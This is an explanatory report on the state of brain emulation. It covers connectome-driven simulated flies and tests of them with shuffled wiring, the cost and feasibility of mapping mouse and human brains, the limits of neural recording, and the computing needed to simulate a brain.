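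Brunton posted the paper about two weeks after Eon announced that it had "uploaded" a fly, and in response to that announcement, according to The Transmitter's *Digital sphinx raises questions about connectome models*. The journal *eLife* has since published the paper with reviews but without revisions. The paper shows convincingly that realistic walking provides almost no evidence about the brain model behind it. Whether the criticism applies to Eon's fly depends on how that fly works.

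### Inside Eon's fly

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) is much more careful than the announcement. The company combined existing models: Shiu and colleagues' brain model, Lappalainen and colleagues' visual system model, and NeuroMechFly's body. (Philip Shiu now works at Eon.) In the video, the fly follows taste cues towards food, stops to clean off virtual dust, walks on and eats.

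The brain model and the body exchange information every 15 milliseconds. When the body touches food or collects dust, the program switches on the matching sensory neurons. It then runs the brain model and checks a handful of neurons to decide what the body should do.

| Neurons that the program reads | What they control |
|---|---|
| DNa01 and DNa02 | Turning |
| oDN1 | Forward speed |
| Antennal descending neurons | Grooming |
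| MN9 | Feeding |

Most of these are descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the nerve cord. A real fly has over 1,000 of them. Eon chose its handful because experiments had already linked them to these behaviours, and its staff set by hand how strongly each one affects the body. The leg movements come from controllers trained to imitate walking flies. The visual system runs, but Eon calls its activity "decorative" because it has little influence on what the fly does.

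Eon compares this to predicting a car's path from its steering wheel, accelerator and brake without simulating the engine. That is a reasonable way to study how a brain gives commands, but the walking itself is no evidence for the brain model, as the sphinx shows. The brain model does determine which of the chosen neurons fire when the fly tastes sugar or gets dusty, but Shiu and colleagues had already shown in 2024 that their model could do this without a body. The embodied fly is therefore a good demonstration and a place to try out ideas, but it adds little new evidence that wiring produces behaviour.

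Eon could get such evidence by repeating the demonstration with a shuffled brain, but its account describes no such test. The company acknowledges that the model has no learning, hormones or internal states such as hunger, so its fly would respond to sugar the same way after a meal as before one. It also says the results don't prove that structure alone is enough to recover everything a fly does. The model's neurons all have identical properties, so it arguably fails even the minimum requirement for a diversity of cell types that Zanichelli and colleagues set for brain emulations.

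### Running the wiring with nothing trained

BANC and MaleCNS allow a stricter experiment because they include the nerve cord and its motor neurons. Minnick and colleagues ran all of BANC as a spiking network with the same settings as Shiu and colleagues' model. Before connecting it to a body, they tested 15 pathways whose roles in the fly are known. A pathway passed only if it carried a signal, stopped carrying it when they rewired the network, and met a criterion for the fly's behaviour they had written down in advance.

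Seven passed. Sugar activated MN9, for example, and adding a bitter taste suppressed it. Neurons that detect an approaching object activated the giant fibre, which triggers a fly's escape jump. As a rule, a pathway worked if it supplied at least 2% of its target's incoming synapses. (The size of the responses varied a lot between models, however. With the sugar neurons firing 200 times a second, MN9 fired about 2 times a second in this version of BANC and 20 times a second in Muñoz Arias's.)

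The model failed to pass the giant fibre's signal to the motor neurons of the jumping muscles, onto which the fibre has only 13 ordinary synapses. In a real fly, electrical junctions between the cells carry this signal. The connectome doesn't record these junctions, but when the researchers added a substitute by hand, the motor neurons fired.

The model's response to smell was wrong in a different way. In a living fly, an odour activates 5 to 10% of the Kenyon cells, the neurons that encode smells in a learning centre called the mushroom body. In the model, it activated 68%, and the activity continued after the odour had gone. The researchers could bring the response into the normal range by cutting the output of one class of neurons to 15% of its original strength. The wiring alone wasn't enough, since they had to know what a normal response looks like to correct the model.

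### The fly that followed its nose

Minnick and colleagues then connected the network to NeuroMechFly and had the simulated fly search for 32 odour sources in nine arenas with walls. It reached 95% of them, while a fly with rewired connections reached 18%. When they replayed the intact fly's leg commands with its senses turned off, the fly reached 2%. Taken at face value, these results are the best evidence so far that untrained wiring can guide a simulated animal through its environment.

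Muñoz Arias rebuilt the experiment and found a simpler explanation. In his account of the original, a hand-written rule slows the legs on whichever side smells more strongly, which turns the fly towards the smell:

leg drive on that side = normal drive × (1 − 0.8 · |e| · v)

Here e is the difference in odour between left and right. The network supplies only one number, v, which is high when the neurons that favour approach are more active than those that favour avoidance. In the rebuilt model, v was 1.5 with the real wiring, 0.15 with shuffled wiring and 0 after he removed the mushroom body's cells. If e is 0.5, the legs on the side with the stronger smell run at 40% of normal with the real wiring, so the fly turns sharply. With shuffled wiring they run at 94%, so it hardly turns, and with no mushroom body the fly ignores the smell.

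To test this, Muñoz Arias fixed v at 1 for every fly.

| Odour sources reached, out of 32 | Minnick and colleagues | Rebuilt model | Rebuilt model with v fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real wiring | 30.3 | 22.8 | 23.5 |
| Shuffled wiring | 5.8 | 6.2 | 22.9 |
| Mushroom body removed | 3.5 | 2.7 | 24.8 |
| Random walk | 2.2 | 1.9 | |

Once every fly had the same v, the one with shuffled wiring navigated as well as the one with real wiring. With the rule switched off instead, the fly with real wiring did no better than a random walk. In MaleCNS, shuffled wiring happened to produce a high v, and the fly with shuffled wiring outperformed the one with real wiring.

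The rebuild reached 71% of the sources with the real wiring, not 95%, so it missed the standard for a faithful copy that Muñoz Arias had set in advance. He also had to guess details such as the layout of the arenas, and an AI coding assistant wrote most of his code. Both papers are preprints. Still, Minnick and colleagues themselves say that the mushroom body's output scales the turns, and the test with a fixed v is hard to explain if the network was steering. The wiring seems to have determined whether the smell was attractive, and the rule steered the fly accordingly. This would also explain another of Minnick and colleagues' results, in which training the mushroom body made the fly avoid a smell it used to approach. The training shifted the balance from approach to avoidance, and the same rule could then steer the fly away.

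### How much shuffling a fly can take

Muñoz Arias also tested both maps without any trained parts, connecting their motor neurons to simulated muscles and motors. Sugar made the fly extend its proboscis in every run. When he pushed a leg joint, the leg's sensors activated motor neurons that resisted the push. He then shuffled the wiring in several ways to find out which of its features these responses depend on.

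| What he shuffled | MN9's response to sugar in BANC | In MaleCNS |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 spikes per second | 51 |
| Connections across the whole nervous system, or within broad classes of neuron | silent | silent |
| Connections within each cell type | 24–45 | 51–54 |
| Only the number of synapses in each connection | silent | 0–4 |

For feeding, it matters which types of neuron connect and how strongly, but not which individual neurons of a type do. That is encouraging for filling gaps in one animal's map with averages from others. But the resistance reflex changed in most of the tests when he shuffled connections within cell types, so for some functions the exact partners matter. They may matter even more for memories, which neither test involved. He usually made only five shuffled networks of each kind, and the real network would fall outside their range by chance one time in three,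 so any single comparison is weak evidence.

Walking needs much more coordination than these reflexes. Guan and colleagues simulated the leg circuits from MaleCNS and from an older map of a male nerve cord, each with about 10,000 neurons. They kept the connections fixed and adjusted just three settings for the whole network. As input, they switched on two descending neurons that make flies walk forwards.

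The simulated leg motor neurons fired rhythmically, as in walking. But many networks with altered wiring also produced rhythms, and 9 of 30 rewired versions of one map and 14 of 30 of the other were at least as rhythmic as the real wiring. A walking rhythm is therefore poor evidence that a model's wiring is right.

Guan and colleagues then measured whether opposing leg muscles took turns. Each joint has muscles that bend it and muscles that straighten it, and walking requires one group to relax while the other pulls. Their score is 1 if the motor neurons for the two groups alternate perfectly at every joint and −1 if they always fire together. The real wiring scored 0.31 in MaleCNS and 0.17 in the other map. No rewired network in the main comparison scored above 0.14 for MaleCNS or 0.08 for the other map.

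The researchers traced this alternation to a pattern that the physiologist Charles Sherrington described over a century ago, in which neurons that excite one muscle also inhibit its opponent. Both real maps had this pattern, but none of the rewired networks did. When the researchers swapped inputs between opposing groups of motor neurons, the alternation disappeared and the groups fired together. Swapping inputs within a group left most of the alternation intact. This is among the strongest evidence that a fly's specific wiring shapes its movements, because no trained or hand-written part could have produced the result. The effect is modest, though, and only one of the four leg joints showed it strongly in both maps.

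Muñoz Arias got a different result for rhythm, which nearly vanished when he shuffled the synapse counts. The results may disagree because Guan and colleagues searched for the best settings for each network separately, whereas he tested the shuffled networks at an input level that suited the real one. A shuffled circuit might still oscillate if it were retuned.

Guan and colleagues' leg circuits have no body, so it is unclear whether their rhythm could make a fly walk. In Muñoz Arias's simulations, the wiring couldn't hold the body up, because the front legs often alternated but the six legs never coordinated. In the air, the fly tipped past 45 degrees within about a quarter of a second, even with simulated versions of the organs that flies use to sense rotation. It flew properly only after he added a flight controller, trained by its developers, that the connectome could steer.

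He suggests several reasons. Synapse counts may be too crude a measure of connection strength, and the model has no neuromodulation and almost no electrical junctions. The body may also be wrong, since it stops rotating much sooner than a real fly's does. The experiments don't yet show which of these explanations are right, so the simulated fly could be falling over because its brain, its body or both are poorly modelled.

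## Whether a mammalian brain can be mapped and recorded

Fly modellers could start from complete wiring maps, but nobody has made one for a mammal. As of September 2026, the largest brain map was of a male fly, according to Januszewski and Jain, and a mouse brain has about 400 times as many neurons. Nobody can record the activity of every cell in a mammalian brain either.

Mapping is an easier problem to solve with money than recording. Researchers map dead tissue, so they can take years and divide the slices among as many microscopes as they can afford. To record a whole brain, they would have to measure all of it at once in a living animal, without damaging it.

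### From a fixed brain to a wiring map

The largest dense map of mouse brain so far is MICrONS, which covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) describes how three institutions made it. A team at Baylor College of Medicine first filmed about 75,000 neurons in a living mouse as it watched videos. The Allen Institute then preserved the brain chemically and cut the filmed region into 27,972 slices, each about 40 nanometres thick. The cutting took 12 days, and people watched the machine around the clock, ready to stop it, because losing several slices in a row would make it hard to follow nerve fibres across the gap.

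Five automated electron microscopes photographed the slices over the next six months and produced 2 petabytes (2 million gigabytes) of images. Software at Princeton lined up the images, traced the cells and marked the synapses. Spot checks suggested that the software had found 89% of the real synapses and that 96% of those it marked were real.

Tracing the fibres is harder than finding synapses. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, a companion paper, describes the two kinds of tracing error. The software can attach a piece of one neuron to another (a false merge) or lose part of a neuron (a false split). Both errors lead to wrong connections in the finished map.

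Even very rare errors add up because the fibres are so long. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that an axon (a neuron's output fibre) that runs for 1 millimetre through slices 20 nanometres thick crosses 50,000 images. Software that makes one mistake per 100,000 images on average would trace that axon correctly about 61% of the time. The longest excitatory axon that proofreaders have corrected in MICrONS is 18.9 millimetres long, and the same software would trace an axon of that length without a mistake less than once in 10,000 attempts.

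People therefore have to check the results. The MICrONS software had fused 17,753 neurons into 7,050 clumps, and the team has since separated nearly all of them. Correcting a single axon usually takes 100 to 1,000 edits, and a full-time proofreader can make 400 to 600 axon edits a week, so one axon can take from a day to more than two weeks. By September 2024 the project had made over a million edits of all kinds.

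*Autoproof (2025)*, a paper on automating proofreading, says that nobody can realistically guarantee that an entire segmentation is correct. Projects instead set a level of completeness for their proofreaders to reach.

### A cubic millimetre of each

The largest comparable human sample comes from temporal cortex that surgeons removed from a woman while treating her epilepsy. Researchers at Harvard and Google published their map of it in 2024.

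| | Mouse sample | Human sample |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | about 1 mm³ | about 1 mm³ |
| Share of the whole brain | 0.2% | 0.00007% |
| Neurons | 84,035 separated so far | about 16,000 |
| Synapses that software detected | 524 million | 150 million |
| Proofread | 1,433 neurons with corrected axons (1.7%) | 104 neurons at release (0.7%) |
| Raw images | 2 petabytes | 1.4 petabytes |

Some of the 1,433 mouse axons are still incomplete, and even a fully corrected axon often forms synapses on cells that haven't been identified. Bae and colleagues follow one mouse neuron that makes 1,412 output synapses. About three-quarters are on cells whose bodies lie inside the sample, and the rest are on fragments that nobody has yet attached to a neuron.

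These samples are still useful for studying how neurons in the cortex connect. Google Research's *Ten years of neuroscience at Google yields maps of human brain* describes rare cases in the human sample in which one axon makes many synapses onto the same neuron, forming an unusually strong connection whose function is unknown. But a modeller can't simulate a cubic millimetre as if it were a small brain, because many of its axons start or end outside it.

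Proofreading is also far too slow for a whole human brain. In the human sample, experts spent more than 3.5 hours correcting each neuron. At that rate, a million full-time proofreaders would take about 150 years to finish one human brain.

### The price of a neuron

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of mapping has fallen from $16,500 per neuron in today's money for the first worm map to roughly $100 for recent zebrafish projects. Most of the saving comes from faster microscopes and software that traces neurons automatically.

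In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a large British research charity, estimated that a complete map of a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for human proofreading. Imaging would take 20 electron microscopes about five years, and the whole project could take 17. Schons, who reports these figures in an Asimov Press essay, argues that recent advances could bring the project down to about $100 million and five years.

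The table below divides these totals by the number of neurons and applies the two mouse rates to a human brain.

| Map | Cost per neuron | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Worm, 1986 | $16,500 | $5 million |
| Larval zebrafish, recent projects | about $100 | about $10 million |
| Mouse, Wellcome's estimate | $100–300 | $7–21 billion |
| Mouse, Schons's estimate | $1.40 | $100 million |
| Human, at Wellcome's rate for a mouse | $100–300 | $9–26 trillion |
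| Human, at Schons's rate for a mouse | $1.40 | $120 billion |

At Wellcome's rate, a human map would cost a large part of a year's output of the American economy. At Schons's rate, it would still be an enormous project, but a group of rich countries could pay for it. Both human figures are probably too low, because imaging costs depend on volume, and a human brain has about 2,700 times the volume of a mouse brain but only about 1,200 times as many neurons. Scaling Schons's total by volume gives $270 billion.

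Zanichelli and colleagues expect the cost to approach $1 per neuron by 2030. They extend a trend drawn from work on worms, flies and fish and from experts' estimates of current costs. Mammalian neurons are much longer and have far more synapses than the neurons of these animals, so progress on them may be a poor guide to the cost per neuron in a mouse.

Storage is a smaller problem. If each data point covers a cube 10 nanometres across and takes up two bytes, images of a whole mouse brain would take up about 1 exabyte (a billion gigabytes), and images of a human brain 2,000 to 2,800 exabytes. Using cubes 25 nanometres across would cut both figures by a factor of almost 16. One compression method has shrunk electron microscope images by up to 128 times without making the neurons harder to trace. At that ratio, the 1 exabyte of mouse images would shrink to about 8 petabytes, four times the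 size of the MICrONS images.

Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that imaging a human brain in ten years would take about 30,000 electron microscopes working in parallel. Advanced microscopes cost $0.5 million to $10 million each, so 30,000 would cost at least $15 billion. The project would also need somewhere to prepare the tissue, and they compare the facilities it would require to modern semiconductor plants.

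### What PATHFINDER would save

Schons's estimate relies on three advances, and Google's PATHFINDER addresses the biggest cost, proofreading. PATHFINDER traces fragments of neurons, proposes ways to join them, and checks whether the resulting shapes look like real neurons. In a test on mouse cortex, it made about a tenth as many axon-tracing errors as earlier software. Its developers estimate that it could let people proofread tissue up to 84 times faster than earlier forecasts for a mouse brain assumed.

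Dividing Wellcome's proofreading cost by 84 gives $83–250 million. Adding Wellcome's imaging costs brings the total to roughly $280–550 million, or $4–8 per neuron. PATHFINDER alone could make a mouse map affordable for a large government programme, but it wouldn't reduce the cost to $100 million.

Another calculation gives a similar answer. Schons puts PATHFINDER's speed at about 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue per hour. If that means an hour of human work, proofreading a mouse brain would take 6.7 million hours, or about 3,300 working years. Even at $30,000 a year per proofreader, wages would use up the whole $100 million.

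Google Research has since reduced tracing errors by 4.4% by training software on artificial neuron shapes from a model called MoGen. It estimates that this would save 157 person-years of proofreading on a whole mouse brain. If proofreading time is proportional to the number of errors, the whole brain would have taken about 3,600 person-years without the improvement, which is close to the estimate from PATHFINDER's speed.

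Other groups are trying to automate more of the proofreading. In *ConnectomeBench2*, Brown, Farkas and colleagues (2026) released more than 716,000 expert proofreading decisions on mouse, human, zebrafish and fly data, and trained a single model on them. They still describe proofreading as the step that limits the field's pace.

### Swelling the brain and colouring its neurons

Expansion microscopy could make imaging cheaper. An ordinary light microscope can't distinguish objects closer than about 250 nanometres, which is too coarse for tracing thin axons. Researchers therefore soak the tissue in a gel that swells in water and pulls the tissue apart evenly. If everything moves 16 times further apart, details that were 20 nanometres apart end up 320 nanometres apart, and a light microscope can distinguish them.

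A method called LICONN has done this in mouse cortex. Its developers expanded the tissue about 16-fold and imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in 6.5 hours. They traced the neurons about as accurately as others do with electron microscopes. They also labelled particular proteins, which showed whether a synapse excites or inhibits and where cells had electrical junctions. Electron microscopes usually miss those junctions, and leaving them out caused problems in the fly models.

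At that speed, one microscope would take about 330 years to image a mouse brain, so a five-year project would need nearly 70 of them. That many is conceivable because LICONN uses a standard type of light microscope that costs much less than an advanced electron microscope.

Another system, ExA-SPIM, is much faster. It imaged whole mouse brains in 24 hours per colour after expanding them threefold, but its resolution is too low to trace every neuron. Nobody has yet combined its speed with LICONN's resolution.

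Swelling tissue 20-fold in each dimension, the figure Schons gives, increases its volume 8,000 times, so a mouse brain would fill about 3.6 litres and a human brain nearly 10,000. Researchers would have to cut the brain into pieces, expand every piece in the same way, and then match up the edges. Zanichelli and colleagues say that nobody has attempted expansion at anything like human scale, and that distortion and differences between batches are still unsolved.

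The remaining advance, protein barcodes from the nonprofit research organisation E11 Bio, should make tracing errors easier to catch. Researchers use viruses to deliver genes for 18 proteins into a living mouse's brain, and each neuron that takes up the genes makes its own combination of the proteins. After the mouse dies, they expand the tissue and stain it for a few proteins at a time, which gives each of these neurons something like a colour. If the tracing software loses an axon at a damaged slice, it can look for a fragment with the same colour on the other side.

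Eighteen proteins, each either present or absent, allow 262,144 combinations, or barcodes. That is far fewer than the mouse's 70 million neurons, but neurons in distant parts of the brain can share a barcode because the software only has to tell apart fragments that might belong to the same neuron.

*E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing* (Payne, Sheridan and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study in the mouse hippocampus. Automatic tracing was eight times as accurate with the barcodes as with a single-colour label, and the software could match fragments across gaps of hundreds of micrometres. But the test covered only about a hundredth of a cubic millimetre, or 0.002% of a mouse brain, and the barcodes help only with neurons that received the genes. Using them on a human brain would require gene therapy throughout the brain of a living person.

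Schons's estimate is therefore a reasonable target for a project that combines all three advances, but nobody has shown that they work together. PATHFINDER's results came from electron microscope images, so it might save less work on expanded tissue. Barcodes could make up for that. If they don't, the final cost could be several times higher than Schons's estimate and still far below Wellcome's.

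### Who is paying for a mouse map

The mouse projects under way cover much less than a whole brain. In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) launched BRAIN CONNECTS, a five-year programme with $150 million for 11 projects. One, led by the Allen Institute, received about $6.1 million in its first year to image up to 10 cubic millimetres of circuits that link the cortex with deeper regions. It plans to use two electron microscopes with 91 beams each. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that imaging a whole mouse brain in five years would take 40 to 50 of these microscopes.

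A Harvard-led project with Google and other partners had $33 million to map 10 cubic millimetres of the mouse hippocampus. Changes in NIH priorities seem to have affected its funding in early 2025, although the technical work appeared to continue without NIH support. In 2026 Google Research said it had recently launched an effort to map a small section of mouse brain. The NIH funds a project that lets outside scientists request proofreading in particular parts of MICrONS.

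A map of ten cubic millimetres, about 2% of a mouse brain, would be ten times the size of MICrONS and a good test of whether costs are falling as quickly as Schons hopes.

### Recording a living mammal

Researchers who record single neurons in mammals have to choose between speed and coverage. Electrodes detect electrical signals directly. The most precise electrode method, patch clamping, seals a glass tube onto one cell. Thin probes with many electrodes record more cells, but less precisely. In calcium and voltage imaging, which zebrafish researchers also use, a microscope films glowing proteins. Calcium signals lag behind the electrical ones because calcium enters a cell only after it fires.

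| Method | Neurons at once in a mouse | Measurements per second | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch clamp | one or a few | over 10,000 | minutes to hours |
| Electrode probes | hundreds to a few thousand | 10,000 or more | months or years for some implants |
| Calcium imaging | up to 1 million | 2 at that scale | hours at a time, repeatable for months |
| Voltage imaging | over 300 | 400 | over 20 minutes |

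Larger numbers in published datasets often come from combining many sessions. The International Brain Laboratory, for example, covered 267 brain areas by inserting probes 547 times in 115 mice. Such data are useful for learning what each area does, but they don't show how all the areas interact in one mouse at one moment.

Zanichelli and colleagues score recording methods by multiplying the number of neurons recorded by the number of measurements per second of each neuron, counting at most 200 per second. The best calcium recording scores 2 million, and the voltage recording scores about 60,000. A complete recording of a mouse brain would score 14 billion, 7,000 times as much as the calcium recording.

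Their two estimates of past progress imply that closing this gap would take roughly 30 to 55 years. By one estimate, recording capacity has grown about a hundredfold since 2008, and by the other, it has grown about fivefold per decade. But sustaining either rate would require getting around several physical limits.

### Why light and electrodes run out

Brain tissue scatters light, so ordinary fluorescence microscopes can see only about 0.2 to 0.3 millimetres into it. Two-photon microscopes use infrared light, which scatters less, and reach 0.6 to 0.8 millimetres. Three-photon microscopes reach 1 to 1.3 millimetres. If a mouse brain were a cube, its sides would be almost 8 millimetres long, so even a three-photon microscope could not see most of it from above. A human brain would be a cube about 11 centimetres across.

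Scanning speed is another limit. Two- and three-photon microscopes usually move a laser from point to point. A single beam visiting 70 million neurons 200 times a second could spend only about 70 trillionths of a second on each, but a fluorescent molecule takes billionths of a second to give off its light. More beams would help, but each adds energy to the tissue, and too much light heats and injures living cells.

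Voltage imaging makes this worse. The proteins it uses sit in the cell's thin membrane instead of filling the cell, so they give off little light. Their brightness changes by 2 to 50% for a voltage change of 100 millivolts, whereas calcium signals can grow more than tenfold. Seeing a millisecond-long spike often requires strong light, which damages the cells and usually limits sessions to minutes. The method works much better in transparent zebrafish larvae than in mice.

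Electrodes avoid these problems but have to touch the brain. If one probe could record 1,000 neurons, recording every neuron in a mouse brain would take 70,000 probes. The brain is smaller than half a cubic centimetre, so that many probes would destroy much of its tissue.

Ultrasound travels through soft tissue much more easily than light does. Current ultrasound methods mostly measure blood flow, at a resolution of about 0.1 millimetres. Researchers have made gas-filled proteins that reflect sound differently when calcium is present, but these take 3.5 seconds to reach half their full signal. In theory, higher frequencies could pick out single neurons across a whole mouse brain, but tissue absorbs much more sound at those frequencies, and nobody has yet made such a recording.

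All of these methods also miss most of the brain's chemistry. Researchers have fluorescent sensors for about 12 to 15 neuromodulators and neuropeptides. Studies have found 500 to 850 peptides in the mouse brain, and although only about half are classical neuropeptides, the sensors detect just a small fraction of that half.

Zanichelli and colleagues think that recording the whole mouse cortex is at least imaginable, but that a complete recording of a human brain at the level of single cells will never be possible. That is a strong claim about future technology, and ultrasound or a method not yet invented might prove it wrong. Still, it would be unwise to plan a human brain emulation that depends on such a recording.

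### Inferring what a neuron does from how it looks

A mammalian emulation would therefore have to get most of its neurons' properties from dead tissue. The plan, like Koene's, is for researchers to learn how structure relates to behaviour in small pieces of brain that they have both recorded and mapped, then apply what they learn to the rest. Zanichelli and colleagues call inferring function directly from structure an unsolved challenge.

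Some small results are encouraging. In 2024 Ashwin Vishwanathan and colleagues mapped about 3,000 neurons in a larval zebrafish's brainstem, in a circuit that helps hold the eyes steady. They built a simple model from the number of synapses between neurons and earlier findings about which cells excite and which inhibit. The model correctly predicted how sensitivity to eye position varied within each group of neurons, as recorded in 20 other fish. But researchers already knew what this circuit was for, and the test compared groups of neurons, not individual ones. A model of the fly's visual system had similar success, but its builders also had to know what the circuit was for, in this case detecting motion.

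MICrONS shows that wiring carries information about function in mammals too. A companion study described by Bae and colleagues found that neurons with similar responses tend to connect to each other, both within and between visual areas. A modeller could therefore better guess how an unrecorded neuron responds from the neurons it connects to. But this is only a tendency, and it doesn't reveal properties such as the voltage at which a cell fires.

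Mapping proteins such as ion channels and receptors may help determine those properties. One expansion microscopy method has imaged more than 20 proteins in the same piece of mouse brain. Software trained for LICONN predicts the locations of certain synaptic proteins from the tissue's structure alone, which could reduce the staining needed in a large project. Neither result shows that protein data can be used to set the correct parameters for a model neuron.

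MICrONS is the obvious dataset for testing the plan in a mammal. Experts have matched more than 15,000 of its mapped neurons to their recordings by hand, so researchers could hide some of the recordings and try to predict them from the anatomy. The test would be limited because most of the neurons' axons haven't been proofread, which leaves their lists of connections incomplete. The mouse was also only watching videos, whereas a stricter test would stimulate chosen neurons, as in the worm.

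A method that works in mice might still fail in people. One comparison found that neurons in macaque monkeys receive two to five times fewer synaptic inputs than the same kinds of neuron in mice, so the relation between structure and function may differ too. Researchers can measure some of this relation in pieces of human brain that surgeons have removed, which stay alive long enough for patch clamping. These measurements would show how individual human cells respond to their inputs and affect their neighbours. To check how distant regions work together, researchers would have only recordings from the few places where patients already have electrodes and the blurred signals from brain scanners.

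## How much computing and detail a mammalian brain needs

Even with a complete wiring map of a mammal's brain and a good account of what every neuron does, a modeller would need a computer big enough to run the model. The size of that computer depends mainly on how much biological detail the model includes, and nobody knows how much is necessary. The largest supercomputers can already hold a network the size of a human brain if its neurons are very simple. Running one with detailed neurons at normal speed would take more than a thousand such machines.

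### From one neuron to a whole brain

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a mouse neuron and its synapses need 0.3 to 4 million arithmetic operations per second (FLOP/s) and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. The low figures are for point neurons and the high ones for neurons with five compartments. For a mouse's 70 million neurons, that makes:

- computing: 70 million × 0.3 to 4 million = 21 to 280 trillion FLOP/s
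- memory: 70 million × 15 to 30 kilobytes = 1 to 2 terabytes

One high-end AI chip can do that much arithmetic, but it can't hold the simulated mouse brain in memory. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, the example Zanichelli and colleagues use, has 288 gigabytes of memory, so the simulation would need four to eight of them.

Multiplying the same computing per neuron by the human brain's 86 billion neurons gives a first estimate of what simulating it would need. The table compares this estimate with El Capitan, an American supercomputer that can do over a billion billion operations per second. A petaFLOP/s is a thousand trillion operations per second.

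| | Mouse | Human | El Capitan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing (petaFLOP/s) | 0.02–0.28 | 26–344 | 1,740 |
| Memory (terabytes) | 1–2 | 1,300–2,600 | 5,400 |

Simulating a human brain would take an estimated 1.5% to 20% of El Capitan's arithmetic capacity and 24% to 48% of its memory. The real requirement is probably higher, because these estimates leave out long-term plasticity, neuromodulators and glia. They also cover only running a finished model, and fitting its parameters could require running it many times.

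The estimates also seem to be based on updating a synapse only when a spike reaches it. Many simulators update everything every 0.1 milliseconds. For a neuron with 4,000 synapses, that means 40 million updates per second, which is ten times the upper estimate even if each update takes a single operation. Human neurons also tend to have longer branches than mouse neurons, so they may need more compartments. But monkey neurons receive fewer synapses than mouse neurons, and if human neurons do too, simulating their synapses would take less computing.

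Other estimates vary far more. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap gave a range of 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ FLOP/s for a human brain, depending on the level of detail. In a 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith added up the brain's known mechanisms and got 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He thought 10¹⁵ was more likely than not to be enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that it would take more than 10²¹. The figures scaled up from the mouse, 2.6 × 10¹⁶ to 3.4 × 10¹⁷, are near the top of his main range or a little above it. But Carlsmith was estimating the computing needed to do what a brain does, given the right software. That much might be enough to run a copy of the brain's algorithms, but simulating its cells may take a lot more.

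### Waiting for memory

Brain simulations rarely use more than a small part of a computer's arithmetic capacity, because each synapse requires a lot of reading from memory and very little calculation. When a model neuron fires, the program has to find all the synapses on its output fibre, read each one's target, strength and delay, and add a small amount to the target's input.

*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest simulation so far, a network of 86 billion neurons run on LineShine, an exascale supercomputer in Shenzhen. Each LineShine processor can do about 60 trillion operations per second and read 4 trillion bytes per second from its fastest memory. If a synapse takes up 12 bytes and needs two operations, the processor can read 333 billion synapses per second and do 667 billion operations on them, about 1% of its maximum.

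CerebroSim sustained 24.44 petaFLOP/s on computers with a combined peak of about 2,200 petaFLOP/s, so it also ran at about 1% of peak. The close match is partly luck, because the program does other work too. At that efficiency, running a human brain at normal speed would take more than one El Capitan, even at the lowest estimate of 26 petaFLOP/s.

The memory also has to be large. JARA's *Ready for Exascale* reports that simulating about 1% of the human brain's neurons took all the main memory of the biggest supercomputers around 2014. CerebroSim's full model needs at least 4,608 of LineShine's nodes, which together have about 2,650 terabytes of memory, close to the upper estimate in the table.

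Processors also have to exchange information about spikes. A neuron's targets can be spread over thousands of processors, and few neurons fire at any moment, so the machine has to send many small messages. In CerebroSim, the average message was 357 bytes long, while the network works best with packets of 4,000 to 8,000 bytes. Sent separately, such messages would use only about 4% of a link's capacity. Feng and colleagues reduced the problem by using the time a spike takes to travel down its fibre in a real brain. A message that isn't due yet can wait and be sent with others going the same way. This and related changes made the whole program 59% to 262% faster than it was with standard methods.

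*Routing brain traffic through the von Neumann bottleneck* (2021) attributes the memory problem to the brain's sparse connections and sparse activity, so clever programming can reduce the problem but not remove it. In that study, better use of memory cut simulation time by up to half.

Faster chips won't help much either. Zanichelli and colleagues report that peak computing speed has grown about threefold every two years, while memory speed has grown 1.6-fold and the speed of links between chips 1.4-fold. Over ten years, those rates make chips about 240 times as fast, memory 10 times and links 5 times.

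### The largest simulations

The Blue Brain Project, which the neuroscientist Henry Markram led in Switzerland, chose detail over size. Its best-known model, from 2015, covered about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses in a third of a cubic millimetre of a young rat's cortex, with each neuron divided into many compartments. Nobody had mapped those synapses, so the team measured the shapes of sample neurons, packed copies of them into a virtual block of tissue, and used statistical rules to decide which contacts between branches became synapses. Without further tuning, the model reproduced a number of experimental findings about how such neurons fire together, but it had no task to perform. *CORTEX* (2024), a paper about another simulator, says the 2015 study focused on when the network synchronises and how the neurons' shapes affect its activity.

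Other teams focused on size. *CORTEX* lists a cat-scale model with 1.6 billion neurons and a model of the human cerebellum with 68 billion. More recently, Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) tested their software on a model of 32 visual areas of the macaque cortex in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*. GeekWire (2025) reported that a team from Japan and the Allen Institute simulated a whole mouse cortex on the supercomputer Fugaku. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022) describes the first spiking model with as many neurons as a human brain, built at Fudan University in Shanghai.

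| Model | Neurons | Synapses | Type of neuron | Time to simulate one second | Source of the wiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macaque visual areas | 4.1 million | 24 billion | Point | 15 seconds | Fibre-tracing studies and statistics |
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku | 9 million | 26 billion | Hundreds of compartments | Up to 32 seconds | Data on cell types and links between regions |
| Fudan human model | 86 billion | 48 trillion | Point | 65 to 119 seconds | MRI scans |
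| CerebroSim | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Point | Not reported | MRI scans |

The Fudan team ran its brain model on 14,012 graphics chips. Each simulated second took 65 seconds to compute when neurons fired 7 times per second, and 119 seconds when they fired 30 times per second. Asimov Press reports that the simulation covered about five minutes of brain time, which would take around ten hours at the slower speed. The team extrapolated the model's wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain. Each neuron had about 600 synapses, which Schons considers five to ten times too few.

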